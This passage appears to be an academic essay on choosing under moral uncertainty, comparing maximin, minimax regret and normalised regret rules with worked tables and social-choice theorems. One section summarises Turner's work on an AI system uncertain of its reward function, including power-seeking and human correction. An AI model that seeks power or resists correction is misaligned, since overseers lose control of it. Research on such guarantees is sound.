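| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal-weight sum | Yes | Yes | No |

No rule can satisfy all three axioms if it also orders the options on each menu, treats states alike, and ranks an option above any other that it beats in every state. By Milnor's theorem, such a rule would have to rank options by the equal-weight sum of their utilities across states, which violates column duplication.

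The TU Delft slides call row adjunction particularly important for their field, column linearity less important, and column duplication unimportant, so they favour Laplace's rule. Maskin thinks column duplication expresses complete ignorance better than any other condition. Column duplication matters a good deal for moral views, because there is no obvious way to count them. Someone might list utilitarianism once, or as five variants that agree about the carbon tax. An agent could divide one hypothesis's weight among the variants, but this amounts to assigning probabilities.

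Worst-case rules remain excluded even if hypotheses need not be treated equally. Suppose that the pairwise ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, is unaffected by separate shifts and a common scaling, and respects improvements under every hypothesis. The utility differences that make one option at least as good as another then fill exactly half of the space, on one side of a plane through zero, so the rule is a weighted sum with fixed, non-negative weights. This supports Savage's remark that a consistent concept of "best" brings probabilities with it, although a weight can also reflect the unit of a hypothesis's utilities.

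Minimax regret satisfies column linearity, but only by weakening row adjunction. Under the weaker version, adding an option leaves the ranking of the existing options unchanged if, under every hypothesis, at least one of them is as good as the new option. E does not meet this condition because it is better than every existing option under hypothesis 2, so adding it can change the ranking.

Puppe and Schlag show which axioms distinguish maximin from minimax regret. They assume that the payoff ranges of different states overlap, and they require a complete and transitive ranking on each menu, symmetry, domination, continuity, column duplication and convexity, which means that mixing two equally good acts is never worse than either. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies these axioms together with full independence from added options and C-independence, the weaker lottery axiom. Minimax regret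 is the only rule that satisfies them together with full independence for lotteries and the weaker independence from added options.

### The same theorem with people in place of hypotheses

D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted Milnor's result to social choice. They consider a finite group of people and at least three options, and they require a complete and transitive ranking for every bounded table of utilities. Four conditions then imply that the planner ranks options by the sum of utilities:

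- **Independence:** the ranking of any two options depends only on the utilities of those two.
- **Strong Pareto:** options that are equally good for everyone tie, and an option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone ranks higher.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging people's names makes no difference.
- **Unit comparability:** a common scaling with separate shifts makes no difference.

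Their proof sorts each option's utilities in increasing order, subtracts the smaller number in each position from both options, and repeats. In the running example, A and C start as (1, 10) and (2, 9). Subtracting 1 in the first position and 9 in the second leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the same once sorted, so A and C tie. The argument uses anonymity to sort and separate shifts to subtract, but it doesn't use the common scaling.

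Maskin translates between the two subjects by treating each state as a person, each decision as a social alternative, and a decision's utility in a state as that person's utility from the alternative.

| Choice under ignorance | Social choice |
|---|---|
| One ordering behind the choices from every menu | A social ordering that satisfies independence |
| Only Pareto-optimal options are acceptable | Strong Pareto |
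| The labels of states do not matter | Anonymity |
| States in which all options are equally good do not matter | Indifferent people do not matter |
| Only the shared ranking of outcomes matters | Ordinal level comparability |

Maskin uses this translation to carry over a result about leximin, a refinement of maximin that compares the lowest utilities first, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin by replacing unit comparability with ordinal level comparability. They also require that indifferent people must not affect the ranking, and they exclude leximax, which starts from the highest utility. The sum satisfies both added conditions too, so the two sets of axioms differ only in the comparisons they allow. An agent that can compare levels can therefore rank options by their worst cases without depending on the menu, but if it can compare only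 gains, the same conditions lead to the sum.

Someone who can compare both zero points and units has more rules to choose from, but other axioms can still exclude worst-case rules. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin assumes full comparability and keeps independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Adding continuity and the condition that indifferent people do not matter again leads to the sum. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (1, 5) below (1, 10) but ranks (1.01, 5) above (1, 10), and would do the same if 1.01 were replaced by any other number greater than 1.

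The proof starts from a theorem of Gerard Debreu's, which implies that the planner adds up g(uᵢ(x)) for some continuous, increasing function g. Let m be the number between 0 and 1 for which g(m) is halfway between g(0) and g(1). Under full comparability, the halfway value of g must occur the same fraction m of the way between any two utilities. It therefore occurs at m² between 0 and m, and at 2m − m² between m and 1. But g(m) is also halfway between the values of g at m² and 2m − m², so

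m = m² + m(2m − 2m²) = 3m² − 2m³.

The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is m = 1/2. Repeating the halving shows that g is a straight line, so the planner adds up the utilities.

Some reasons for accepting the axioms for people do not apply to moral hypotheses. If two people have exactly the same interests, most people would count both, but listing the same moral hypothesis twice adds nothing to the case for it. The equal-weight sum is therefore easier to defend for people than for hypotheses.

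### Is menu dependence a fault?

A defender of minimax regret can say that the options it responds to are relevant. *Maximin Safety* imagines someone with $10 who can buy one $10 lottery ticket or two $5 tickets. Being able to burn the money instead should not affect the choice, and under minimax regret it does not. E differs from burning the money because it shows how much the government could achieve if hypothesis 2 is correct. With E available, choosing B risks a mistake of size 16, and choosing C risks one of size 11.

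The critic can reply that E changes nothing about the choice between B and C. With or without E, choosing C instead of B gains 5 under hypothesis 2 and loses 4 under hypothesis 1. E increases the shortfalls of both options under hypothesis 2 by the same amount, and the government won't choose E anyway.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example in which the added option is a larger gamble. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen and broken either one or ten of them. The customer will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check, which carries a penalty.

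| | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret | Largest regret with the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000 | −20,000 | | 20,000 |

With only the first three options, the robot checks. Adding an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing makes it continue without checking, even though it rejects the new option. The new option doubles the best possible result if only one cupcake is broken, so caution now leads to more regret in that case.

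With a single set of probabilities, the reversal would not occur. The expected regret of x is

∑pᵢ max uᵢ(y) − ∑pᵢuᵢ(x),

and the first sum is the same for every option. Minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, whatever the menu. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this kind of menu dependence to identify ambiguity, meaning that the agent does not rely on a single set of probabilities. On this view the reversals are a sign of unresolved uncertainty, but this doesn't tell us whether an uncertain agent should accept them.

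Halpern and Leung's own rule multiplies the regrets under each hypothesis by a weight that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. If a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39, while the weight on one broken cupcake stays at 1. Continuing then ranks above checking on both menus, though the new option ranks above both actions when it is available. Evidence can therefore remove a reversal when the uncertainty is about facts, but moral views do not usually make predictions that the agent could test in this way.

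Manski rejects the requirement that choices be consistent across menus. In *Actualist rationality* (2011), he argues that an agent wants a reasonable choice from the options it actually has, and need not care what it would have chosen from a different menu. On this view, any rule that respects dominance is rational, and expected utility has no special status. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) still focuses on minimax regret as a rule for choosing policies.

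This reply is strongest for a single choice from a known menu. An agent that meets its options one at a time can end up worse off by using the rule. Suppose it holds Q from the earlier table and can exchange it for P at a loss of 0.1 units under every hypothesis. The loss changes P's advantage from 3 against 2 to 2.9 against 2.1, so the agent makes the exchange. It then exchanges P for R and R for Q, losing another 0.1 units each time. It ends up with Q again, 0.3 units worse off under every hypothesis.

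An agent that foresaw the three offers could apply minimax regret to whole plans instead. It would never choose the full circuit, because keeping Q is better under every hypothesis. But a government that discovers new policies as it deliberates often won't know which offers are coming. Officials who want a particular result can also propose extreme plans just to change the comparison.

Experiments show that people's choices also depend on the menu, but in a different way. *Maximin Safety* reports one in which 36% of 106 people chose a nice pen over $6 in cash. Of another 115 people who could also choose an unattractive pen, 46% chose the nice one and 2% the unattractive one. Minimax regret cannot explain the change if the unattractive pen is worse than the nice one in every state. Maximin joy can, because it measures each option against the worst one available.

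An agent could avoid menu dependence by measuring regret from the best conceivable option under each hypothesis, whether or not it is available. Shifts would still cancel, and all its choices from actual menus would follow one ordering. But the ranking of B and C would depend on utilities that neither option has, which violates d'Aspremont and Gevers's independence condition. The agent would choose C from the original menu if the highest conceivable utilities were 10 and 20, but A if they were 15 and 9. It would in effect be using maximin and counting the best conceivable option under each hypothesis as equally good, which is the kind of level comparison that minimax regret was supposed to avoid.

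## Can a worst-case rule ignore both zero points and units?

Maximin requires comparisons of utility levels across hypotheses, and minimax regret requires comparisons of gains. If a rule's choices stayed the same when each utility function was shifted and rescaled separately, it would require neither, so an agent could use it without knowing how the hypotheses' scales relate. In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's impossibility theorem to rules of this kind. Some worst-case rules avoid the impossibility by using the available options to set the units.

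### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

Take two options and one hypothesis, under which they have different utilities s and t. A scaling and a shift can turn these into any other two numbers s′ and t′ in the same order, with

a = (t′ − s′) / (t − s) and b = s′ − as.

The factor a is positive because t′ − s′ has the same sign as t − s. If s and t are equal, a shift alone is enough. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use this step in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* to prove that if a rule ranks options two at a time and its rankings don't change under separate scalings and shifts, they also don't change under a separate increasing function for each hypothesis.

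Here are B and C from the running example, with two equally valid ways of rewriting their utilities under hypotheses 1 and 2.

| | Original numbers | First rewriting | Second rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (6, 4) | (1000, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C | (2, 9) | (0, 1) | (0, 1000) |

If a rule's ranking of B and C depends only on those two options, and not on zero points or units, the ranking must be the same in all three columns. It can depend on the fact that B is better under hypothesis 1 and C is better under hypothesis 2, but not on how much better.

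If the rule also treats the hypotheses alike, this information is not enough to rank options sensibly. The options (1, 0) and (0, 1) must then tie. Shifting and rescaling the utilities under each hypothesis extends this tie to any two options where one is better under hypothesis 1 and the other under hypothesis 2. So B ties with C. An option with utilities of 5 and 3 also ties with C, and therefore with B, even though B is better under both hypotheses.

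Sen's theorem does not assume that the rule treats the hypotheses alike. With at least two hypotheses and three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- For every possible table of utilities, it ranks all the options, allowing ties.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two.
- It ranks an option above any other that is worse under every hypothesis.
- It does not simply follow one hypothesis in every case.
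- Its ranking stays the same when we scale and shift each hypothesis separately.

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) quotes Sen's comment that cardinality (information about the sizes of gains) "alone seems to kill no dragons". Roberts explains that it doesn't help because, under one hypothesis, we need at least three options to compare two gains, such as the gain from C to B and the gain from B to A. The second condition allows the rule to use only two options.

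A worst-case rule could drop one of the conditions. It could follow a single hypothesis, but then it would no longer deal with the agent's uncertainty. It could instead leave some options unranked and fall back on Pareto comparisons, but these don't rank A, B and C.

Fixing the zero points would also help, because the proof works only if both the zero and the unit can change. Baccelli points out that if utilities are positive and have fixed zeros, a rule can multiply them together and meet the other conditions. In the running example, the products are 10 for A, 24 for B and 18 for C, and rescaling the utilities under one hypothesis multiplies all three products by the same factor. But adding 20 to every utility under hypothesis 2 changes the products to 210, 144 and 58, so the choice moves from B to A. This rule is also not a worst-case rule, since multiplying utilities is equivalent to adding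 their logarithms.

That leaves the second condition, which ordinary minimax regret already violates.

### Dividing regret by the range

The range-normalised regret of x under hypothesis i is its regret divided by the gap between the best and the worst option on the menu under that hypothesis:

(max uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) / (max uᵢ(y) − min uᵢ(y)).

The rule picks the option whose largest range-normalised regret is smallest. If we replace uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, the shift bᵢ cancels within each difference, and the factor aᵢ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Range-normalised regret therefore doesn't depend on the zero or unit we use for each hypothesis.

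We can also apply the normalisation to the utilities first. Let

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ(y)) / (max uᵢ(y) − min uᵢ(y)),

so that the best option under each hypothesis has a value of 1 and the worst has 0. The range-normalised regret of x is then 1 − vᵢ(x), and its largest regret is 1 minus its lowest value. The option with the smallest largest regret is therefore the one with the highest lowest value, so minimax regret and maximin make the same choice on every menu. Maximin joy joins them, because measuring up from the worst option now means measuring up from 0.

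| | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Lowest value | Largest range-normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three rules pick B. They would still pick B if we used 20, 50 and 100 for hypothesis 2, since 50 is also 3/8 of the way from 20 to 100.

Whether this avoids comparing the hypotheses is disputed. The economists Dhillon and Mertens, who gave axioms for adding up utilities normalised in this way, took their theorem to refute the view that social choice requires comparisons between people. Baccelli disagrees. For any choice of zeros and units, B is halfway from worst to best under hypothesis 1 and 3/8 of the way under hypothesis 2, so comparing the two fractions is meaningful. But it is still a comparison, and the rule can make it only because it uses options other than the two it is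 ranking. On Baccelli's account, dropping independence is a way of allowing such comparisons.

The rule depends heavily on those other options. If A and B are the only options, each is best under one hypothesis and worst under the other, so each has a maximum range-normalised regret of 1. The same tie occurs whenever there are only two options and the hypotheses disagree about which is better, however lopsided the utilities are. Adding C breaks the tie in favour of B.

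*On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont 2012) defends a change of this kind in a case with the same structure. Once C is available, B is a compromise and A is an extreme, which is a good reason for a group to prefer B. It is less clear why B's position between two other options should count in its favour for a single agent that wants to do what is right.

### Turner's proportional regret

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) arrives at the same quantity for an AI system that is unsure of its goal. The options are policies, which specify what the system does in each state of its environment. The hypotheses are reward functions, which score the states. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

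Proportional regret is the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen policy, divided by the difference in value between the best policy and the worst. It is therefore range-normalised regret on a menu that contains every policy. Turner sets it to 0 if all policies have the same value.

Turner rejects ordinary regret because it changes when we multiply a reward function by a positive constant, although the same policies remain optimal. Relative regret, which is one minus the competitive ratio, changes when we add a constant to every reward. Turner proves that neither operation changes proportional regret.

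Even under this measure, worst-case guarantees can be weak. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy's proportional regret changes from p to 1 − p, and one of these is at least 1/2. If both reward functions are possible and the agent cannot learn which is correct, every policy therefore loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case.

Correction can improve on this. Suppose a human can switch the system to an optimal policy after t steps, and the system can always return to its starting state within k more. Its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, the bound is about 0.10. The bound depends on the system being able to return. Turner also describes an environment where the first move is irreversible and every policy has the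 maximum regret under some reward function.

### Wilson's two families

Other denominators besides the range also work. In *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, Wilson divides the regret under each hypothesis by a quantity that depends on the hypothesis and the menu but is the same for every option. If shifting the utilities leaves this quantity unchanged and rescaling them multiplies it by the same factor, the resulting ratio depends on neither the zero point nor the unit.

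In the first family, the denominator summarises the regrets of all the options on the menu. It could be the largest regret (which is the range), the mean regret, or another weighted average of the regrets sorted by size. In the second family, the denominator is the regret of an invented option, which could have the lowest score on the menu for every objective. This requires separate scores on several objectives, so it can't be used with a table that lists only utilities.

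Wilson's earlier example of a company choosing between two products shows how the families differ. Product α had a reputation score of 20 and a profit of 2 euros, while product β had a reputation score of 44 and a profit of 1 euro. Under ordinary minimax regret, the choice depended on the unit of money. Every rule in the first family ranks the two products equally because there are only two options.

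For the second family, we can invent a product with the lower score on each objective, 20 and 1. If only profit matters, β and the invented product both fall short of α by 1, so β's ratio is 1. If reputation has a weight of 1/5 and profit 4/5, α falls short of β by 4 and the invented product falls short of β by 4.8, so α's ratio is about 0.83. This rule recommends α whether profit is measured in euros or cents.

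Wilson then asks whether a change that seems to favour an option can make its relative regret worse, and considers three such changes:

1. The option itself improves.
2. Other options get worse, but the best utility on the menu stays the same.
3. The best option gets worse, but remains the best.

In the first family, the first two changes never raise an option's relative regret, and the third never raises it if it was at most 1. Dividing by the range keeps relative regret at or below 1, so that rule passes all three tests. Wilson proves that the only continuous members of this family that pass are the range and its multiples. In the second family, dividing by the regret of the option with the lowest score on every objective also passes all three tests.

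A common alternative is to rescale every objective to a range of 1 and then apply ordinary minimax regret. This is also invariant, but it fails the second test. Making one option worse can lower the highest score on some objective, which shrinks that objective's range and raises the relative regret of the other options.

These results are about one option's relative regret under one hypothesis. Changing a bad option could still alter the choice among the good ones.

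### The worst option sets the unit

Suppose the government adds option D, a wasteful coal subsidy with a utility of 2 under hypothesis 1 and −91 under hypothesis 2. B is better than D under both hypotheses, so nobody would choose D. But adding D stretches the range of utilities under hypothesis 2 from 8 to 100.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Regret ÷ range, hypothesis 1 | Regret ÷ range, hypothesis 2 | Largest |
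|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice moves from B to A, as it would for any utility of D below −7 under hypothesis 2. Ordinary minimax regret still picks B because D is not the best option under any hypothesis, and maximin still picks B because D's lowest utility is far below B's. Maximin joy, however, switches to A because D moves the point from which it measures gains.

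Oddly, the enormous harm that D could do if hypothesis 2 is correct gives that hypothesis less influence over the choice between A, B and C. Wilson's second test does not rule this out. If D's utility under hypothesis 2 falls from 1 to −91, the relative regrets of A and B under that hypothesis both fall, as the test requires. But A's falls from 1 to 0.08, which removes the only reason for rejecting A.

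Dividing by the mean regret does not help here. With D on the menu, the mean regrets are 5 and 28.25, so the largest relative regret is about 0.28 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.6 for C.

Before calculating the ranges, the agent could remove every option that is worse than another under all hypotheses. This would remove D. But if D had a utility of 10.01 under hypothesis 1, it would be slightly better than every other option there, so it would not be removed and the rule would still pick A.

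Sprumont instead assumes that the menu contains only ethically acceptable options, and calls defining them a fundamental ethical issue. When the uncertainty is about ethics, the hypotheses may differ on which options are acceptable. Under hypothesis 1, D is no worse than C.

This also makes the rule easy to manipulate. An official who wants the steep tax, C, can add an option with utilities of −90 and 1. The range under hypothesis 1 becomes 100, the largest range-normalised regrets of A, B and C become 1, 0.625 and 0.08, and the rule picks C. Adding an option that is terrible under one hypothesis, and no better than the existing worst under the others, has the same effect as scaling down that hypothesis. Since minimax regret can select any Pareto-optimal option under some scaling factors, someone who can add terrible options can get any Pareto-optimal option selected. To manipulate ordinary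 minimax regret, they would need an option that is better than all the others under some hypothesis, which is much harder to find than a terrible one.

### Small stakes and indifference

A rule that ignores units gives every hypothesis the same range, no matter how little is at stake under it. Suppose gains under hypothesis 2 are a millionth of their size in the running example. The rule still picks B over A, giving up 4 units under hypothesis 1 to gain 3 millionths of a unit under hypothesis 2.

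A defender can reply that if gains under the two hypotheses are incomparable, it makes no sense to call the stakes under one of them tiny. This reply is fair for a single choice, but not for an agent that makes several, because the agent can compare the stakes of two decisions under the same hypothesis without comparing gains across hypotheses.

An agent might face two separate decisions whose utilities add together. The first matters a lot under hypothesis 1 and little under hypothesis 2, and the reverse is true of the second.

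| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best under hypothesis 1 | (100, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Compromise | (50, 0.5) | (0.5, 50) |
| Best under hypothesis 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 100) |

In each decision, the compromise is halfway from worst to best under both hypotheses, so range-normalised regret selects it both times. The two compromises total (50.5, 50.5). Following hypothesis 1 in the first decision and hypothesis 2 in the second would have totalled (100, 100), which is better under both hypotheses.

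Ordinary minimax regret makes these better choices if we multiply the utilities under hypothesis 2 by any factor between 0.02 and 50, so even a very rough comparison of units is enough to avoid the loss. An agent that knew about both decisions in advance would also choose the better plan if it applied range-normalised regret to the nine possible plans. But an agent that meets its decisions one at a time resets the units at each decision.

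If a hypothesis assigns every option the same utility, its range is 0 and the ratio is 0/0. Turner and Wilson both set the regret to 0 here. Sprumont gives every option a normalised utility of 1, which also makes the rule ignore the hypothesis. This is sensible, but it means the choice can change abruptly. If we shrink the utilities under hypothesis 2 towards 0 in the running example, the rule picks B however small they get. When they reach 0, only hypothesis 1 counts and the rule picks A.

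### Invariance does not single out a rule

Even if we accept these drawbacks, we still have to choose among many worst-case rules that neither change affects, and these rules can give different answers. The next table gives the regrets of four options, followed by each option's largest relative regret under two rules from Wilson's first family.

| | Regret under hypothesis 1 | Regret under hypothesis 2 | Largest, dividing by the range | Largest, dividing by the mean regret |
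|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| G | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2.22 |
| J | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 |

The ranges are 10 under hypothesis 1 and 8 under hypothesis 2, so dividing by the range makes a regret of 4 count for less under hypothesis 1, and that rule picks F. The mean regrets are 4.5 and 5, so dividing by the mean makes the same regret count for less under hypothesis 2, and that rule picks G. H and J affect the choice only through their effect on the ranges and means.

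Both rules are invariant, so invariance can't decide between them. One argument for dividing by the range is that the range doesn't depend on how many times we list an option. If we list F twice, the mean regrets become 4.4 and 4, and dividing by the mean now favours F. Wilson's third test also favours the range. If G gets worse by 1 under hypothesis 1, it is still the best option there and H is closer to it than before, but H's regret divided by the mean rises from 2.22 to 2.4. Wilson does not treat this as decisive and suggests that we should not always expect a rule to pass the third test.

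Another invariant rule needs only each hypothesis's ranking of the options. It is a worst-case version of the Borda count, a voting method that scores an option by the number of options below it. The rule picks the option whose lowest count across the hypotheses is highest. In the running example, A has two options below it under hypothesis 1 and none under hypothesis 2, B has one under each, and C has none and two, so the rule picks B. It still picks B if we add D, but it switches to A if we instead add two slightly worse versions of A, such as (9.9, 0.9) and (9.8, 0.8). A then has four options below it under hypothesis 1 and two under hypothesis 2, while B has one and three.

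Rules other than worst-case rules can also be invariant. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, fixes the status quo at zero and divides each person's utility by the most that person could achieve. The axioms include invariance to separate scalings, and they permit a family of rules. Each rule has a set of weights on the people and scores an option by its lowest weighted sum of normalised utilities. The rule is maximin on these utilities if the set contains all weights, and it adds them up if the set contains only equal weights.

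We can apply this family to the values in the running example, where the worst option under each hypothesis has value 0. If each hypothesis's weight can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, B wins with a score of 0.425, while A and C score 0.4. If the weights can vary only from 0.45 to 0.55, A and C tie for first with 0.45, and B scores about 0.43.

Nakamura's reason for scale invariance also applies better to people than to moral hypotheses. If two people had the same opportunities and one became more productive through effort, it may be fair for that person's share to grow in proportion. The scale of a moral hypothesis does not come from effort, so this argument gives no reason to normalise it.

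Sprumont does give axioms that lead to normalising by the range. For menus with lotteries, they single out leximin on the normalised utilities. Three of them are familiar: Pareto, treating people alike, and ignoring anyone who is indifferent between the two options being compared. The fourth, preference for compromise, applies when people disagree about two options and everyone places a third between them. The third must then be at least as good as the worse of the two. This is a strong requirement. In the running example, an option with utilities of 2.01 and 1.01 counts as a compromise between A and C, though it is barely better than the worst under each hypothesis.

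The fifth axiom determines the normalisation. It allows a new option to change the ranking of the others only if that option is better than someone's best or worse than someone's worst. Listing F twice shows that the rule that divides by the mean violates this axiom, whereas adding D is a case the axiom exempts. Sprumont sees no "compelling ethical reasons" for the axiom and defends it mainly as a practical convenience, because it lets only fairly radical changes to the menu affect the ranking.

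## What could supply the missing comparisons?

An agent with n hypotheses must supply n − 1 numbers to use minimax regret and twice as many to use maximin, but it doesn't need a separate judgement for each number. One gain that is equally large under every hypothesis fixes all the units, which is enough for minimax regret. To use maximin, the agent also needs one outcome that is equally good under every hypothesis.

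### One agreed gain and one agreed level

Suppose the agent in the running example adds a third hypothesis, and each hypothesis has its own arbitrary scale. The table includes two outcomes that are not on the menu and differ only in whether a certain patient receives treatment.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 50 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 1 |
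| Patient untreated | 3 | 40 | −1 |
| Patient treated | 5 | 60 | 0 |

Treatment adds 2 under hypothesis 1, 20 under hypothesis 2 and 1 under hypothesis 3. If the agent judges these three gains equally large, it can divide each column by that column's gain, so that treatment adds 1 under every hypothesis.

Under hypotheses 1, 2 and 3, A's regrets are then 0, 4 and 1; B's are 2, 2.5 and 2; and C's are 4, 0 and 0. The largest regrets for A, B and C are 4, 2.5 and 4, so minimax regret picks B.

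Maximin still can't choose. If the agent judges that the untreated outcome is equally good under every hypothesis, it can give that outcome a utility of 0:

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(untreated)) / (uᵢ(treated) − uᵢ(untreated)).

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |

Maximin picks B, but it would pick A if A were the outcome that is equally good under every hypothesis, and C if C were. Minimax regret picks B in all three cases because the units don't change between them.

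The treated outcome now has a utility of 1 under every hypothesis. Agreeing on the utilities of two outcomes is therefore the same as agreeing on one gain and one level, which fixes the zero and unit of every utility function.

This method requires every hypothesis to rank the treated outcome above the untreated one. If treatment makes no difference under some hypothesis, the formula divides by zero. The agent could instead link hypotheses 1 and 2 through one gain, and hypotheses 2 and 3 through another. These two links also determine how hypotheses 1 and 3 compare, so a direct comparison of 1 and 3 could contradict them.

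### Savage's two shortcuts

Savage considered the related difficulty that people may be too vague about their own utilities to write them down. He thought this mattered less when a commodity such as money, lives or hospital bed days was nearly proportional to utility and could stand in for it.

With several hypotheses, a commodity fixes the units only if one more unit of it is an equally large gain under all of them. Suppose saving a future life is worth a tenth as much as saving a present one under hypothesis 1, and just as much under hypothesis 2. If we use present lives as the common commodity, future lives are worth ten times as much under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1. If we use future lives, present lives are worth a tenth as much under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1. If using present lives gives the original numbers in the running example, using future lives instead multiplies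 every utility under hypothesis 2 by 0.1 relative to hypothesis 1, and minimax regret switches from choosing B to choosing A.

Savage's other shortcut, which he credits to von Neumann, applies when there are only two possible consequences, such as a venture's success or failure. We can then set failure to 0 and success to 1 without loss of generality.

If the hypotheses disagree only about how much better success is than failure, and each option's probability of success is known, they all rank the options by that probability. The option most likely to succeed is then best under every hypothesis, so maximin and minimax regret both pick it however each utility function is shifted and rescaled.

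The shortcut fails if the hypotheses define success differently. Suppose option X has a 90% chance of success by hypothesis 1's definition and a 30% chance by hypothesis 2's, while option Y has chances of 50% and 60%.

| | Largest regret, success worth 1 under both | Lowest utility, success worth 1 under both | Largest regret, success worth 2 under hypothesis 2 | Lowest utility, success worth 2 under hypothesis 2 |
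|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1 under both hypotheses, minimax regret picks X and maximin picks Y. If success is instead worth 2 under hypothesis 2, minimax regret picks Y and maximin picks X. Setting success to 1 is harmless for one utility function, but doing it for two requires assuming that success matters equally under both.

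### What philosophers have looked for

Most work on moral uncertainty aims to maximise expected value, which needs comparable units but not comparable levels. Tarsney calls maximising expected value the paradigm rule for combining theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, calls it the most widely suggested rule and notes that it requires comparing differences between options rather than absolute levels. *Moral Uncertainty* sets level comparisons aside and uses "comparable" to mean only that differences are comparable.

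Minimax regret can therefore use most of what this literature offers, while maximin usually needs something more. One exception is work by Christian Tarsney and Ron Aboodi, who *Moral Uncertainty* reports have studied theories that share a ranking of levels but do not measure gains. They argue that any acceptable rule must respect stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

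This condition is weak. If the two hypotheses in the running example are equally likely, none of the three options dominates another. For example, A is more likely than C to reach a level of 10 but less likely to reach a level of 2. Maximin would choose among them using the same shared ranking, but Tarsney and Aboodi assume that ranking and do not explain where it comes from.

### Giving theories an equal say

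Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose scaling each theory's utilities to the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. They prefer this to equalising the ranges because they think it better captures the idea of giving every theory an "equal say".

*Moral Uncertainty* uses geometry to explain one of its arguments for equalizing variance. With two options, a theory is a point on a plane whose coordinates are the options' utilities. A theory that is indifferent between the options lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice. The further a theory is from the diagonal, the more influence it has. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's utilities, which is the square root of their variance, so theories have equal influence when their variances are equal. The same argument works for any finite number of options.

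Scaling the utility functions to have equal variance gives minimax regret the common units it needs. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to calculate the variance across all the menus an agent might face, weighted by each menu's prior probability, because rescaling separately for each menu can produce cyclical choices. An agent that uses minimax regret to avoid probabilities would then still have to assign them to menus, though not to moral theories.

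The method doesn't supply a way to compare levels across theories. Subtracting each theory's mean doesn't change which option maximises expected value, but under maximin it would amount to claiming that the average option is equally good according to every theory.

Equal say is a policy for agents whose theories are incomparable, and it can conflict with comparisons that seem obvious. *Moral Uncertainty* describes two forms of utilitarianism that agree about humans, but only one gives weight to animals, counting each as half a human. Suppose the agent can save either 100 humans or 800 animals. The first theory values these options at 100 and 0, and the second at 100 and 400. The largest regret is 300 for saving the humans and 100 for saving the animals, so minimax regret saves the animals.

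In the book's example, equalising the theories' ranges divides every utility under the second theory by 5. The largest regret from saving the humans falls to 60, and saving them becomes the minimax regret choice. Saving 100 humans is now worth 100 under the first theory but only 20 under the second, although the theories were supposed to agree about the value of saving humans.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparisons between theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory. Better comparisons would not always prevent this for worst-case rules. Suppose an agent faces the running example twice and the utilities add up. Both rules pick B each time, for a total of (12, 8), but choosing A once and C once would give (12, 10).

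### Looking for common ground

Another approach, suggested by the philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli, looks for a gain that two theories value equally. In Sepielli's version, two theories agree about the size of the gains between three options if the ratio of those gains is the same in both. *Moral Uncertainty* shows that this test gives contradictory results, and reports that Sepielli has since given it up.

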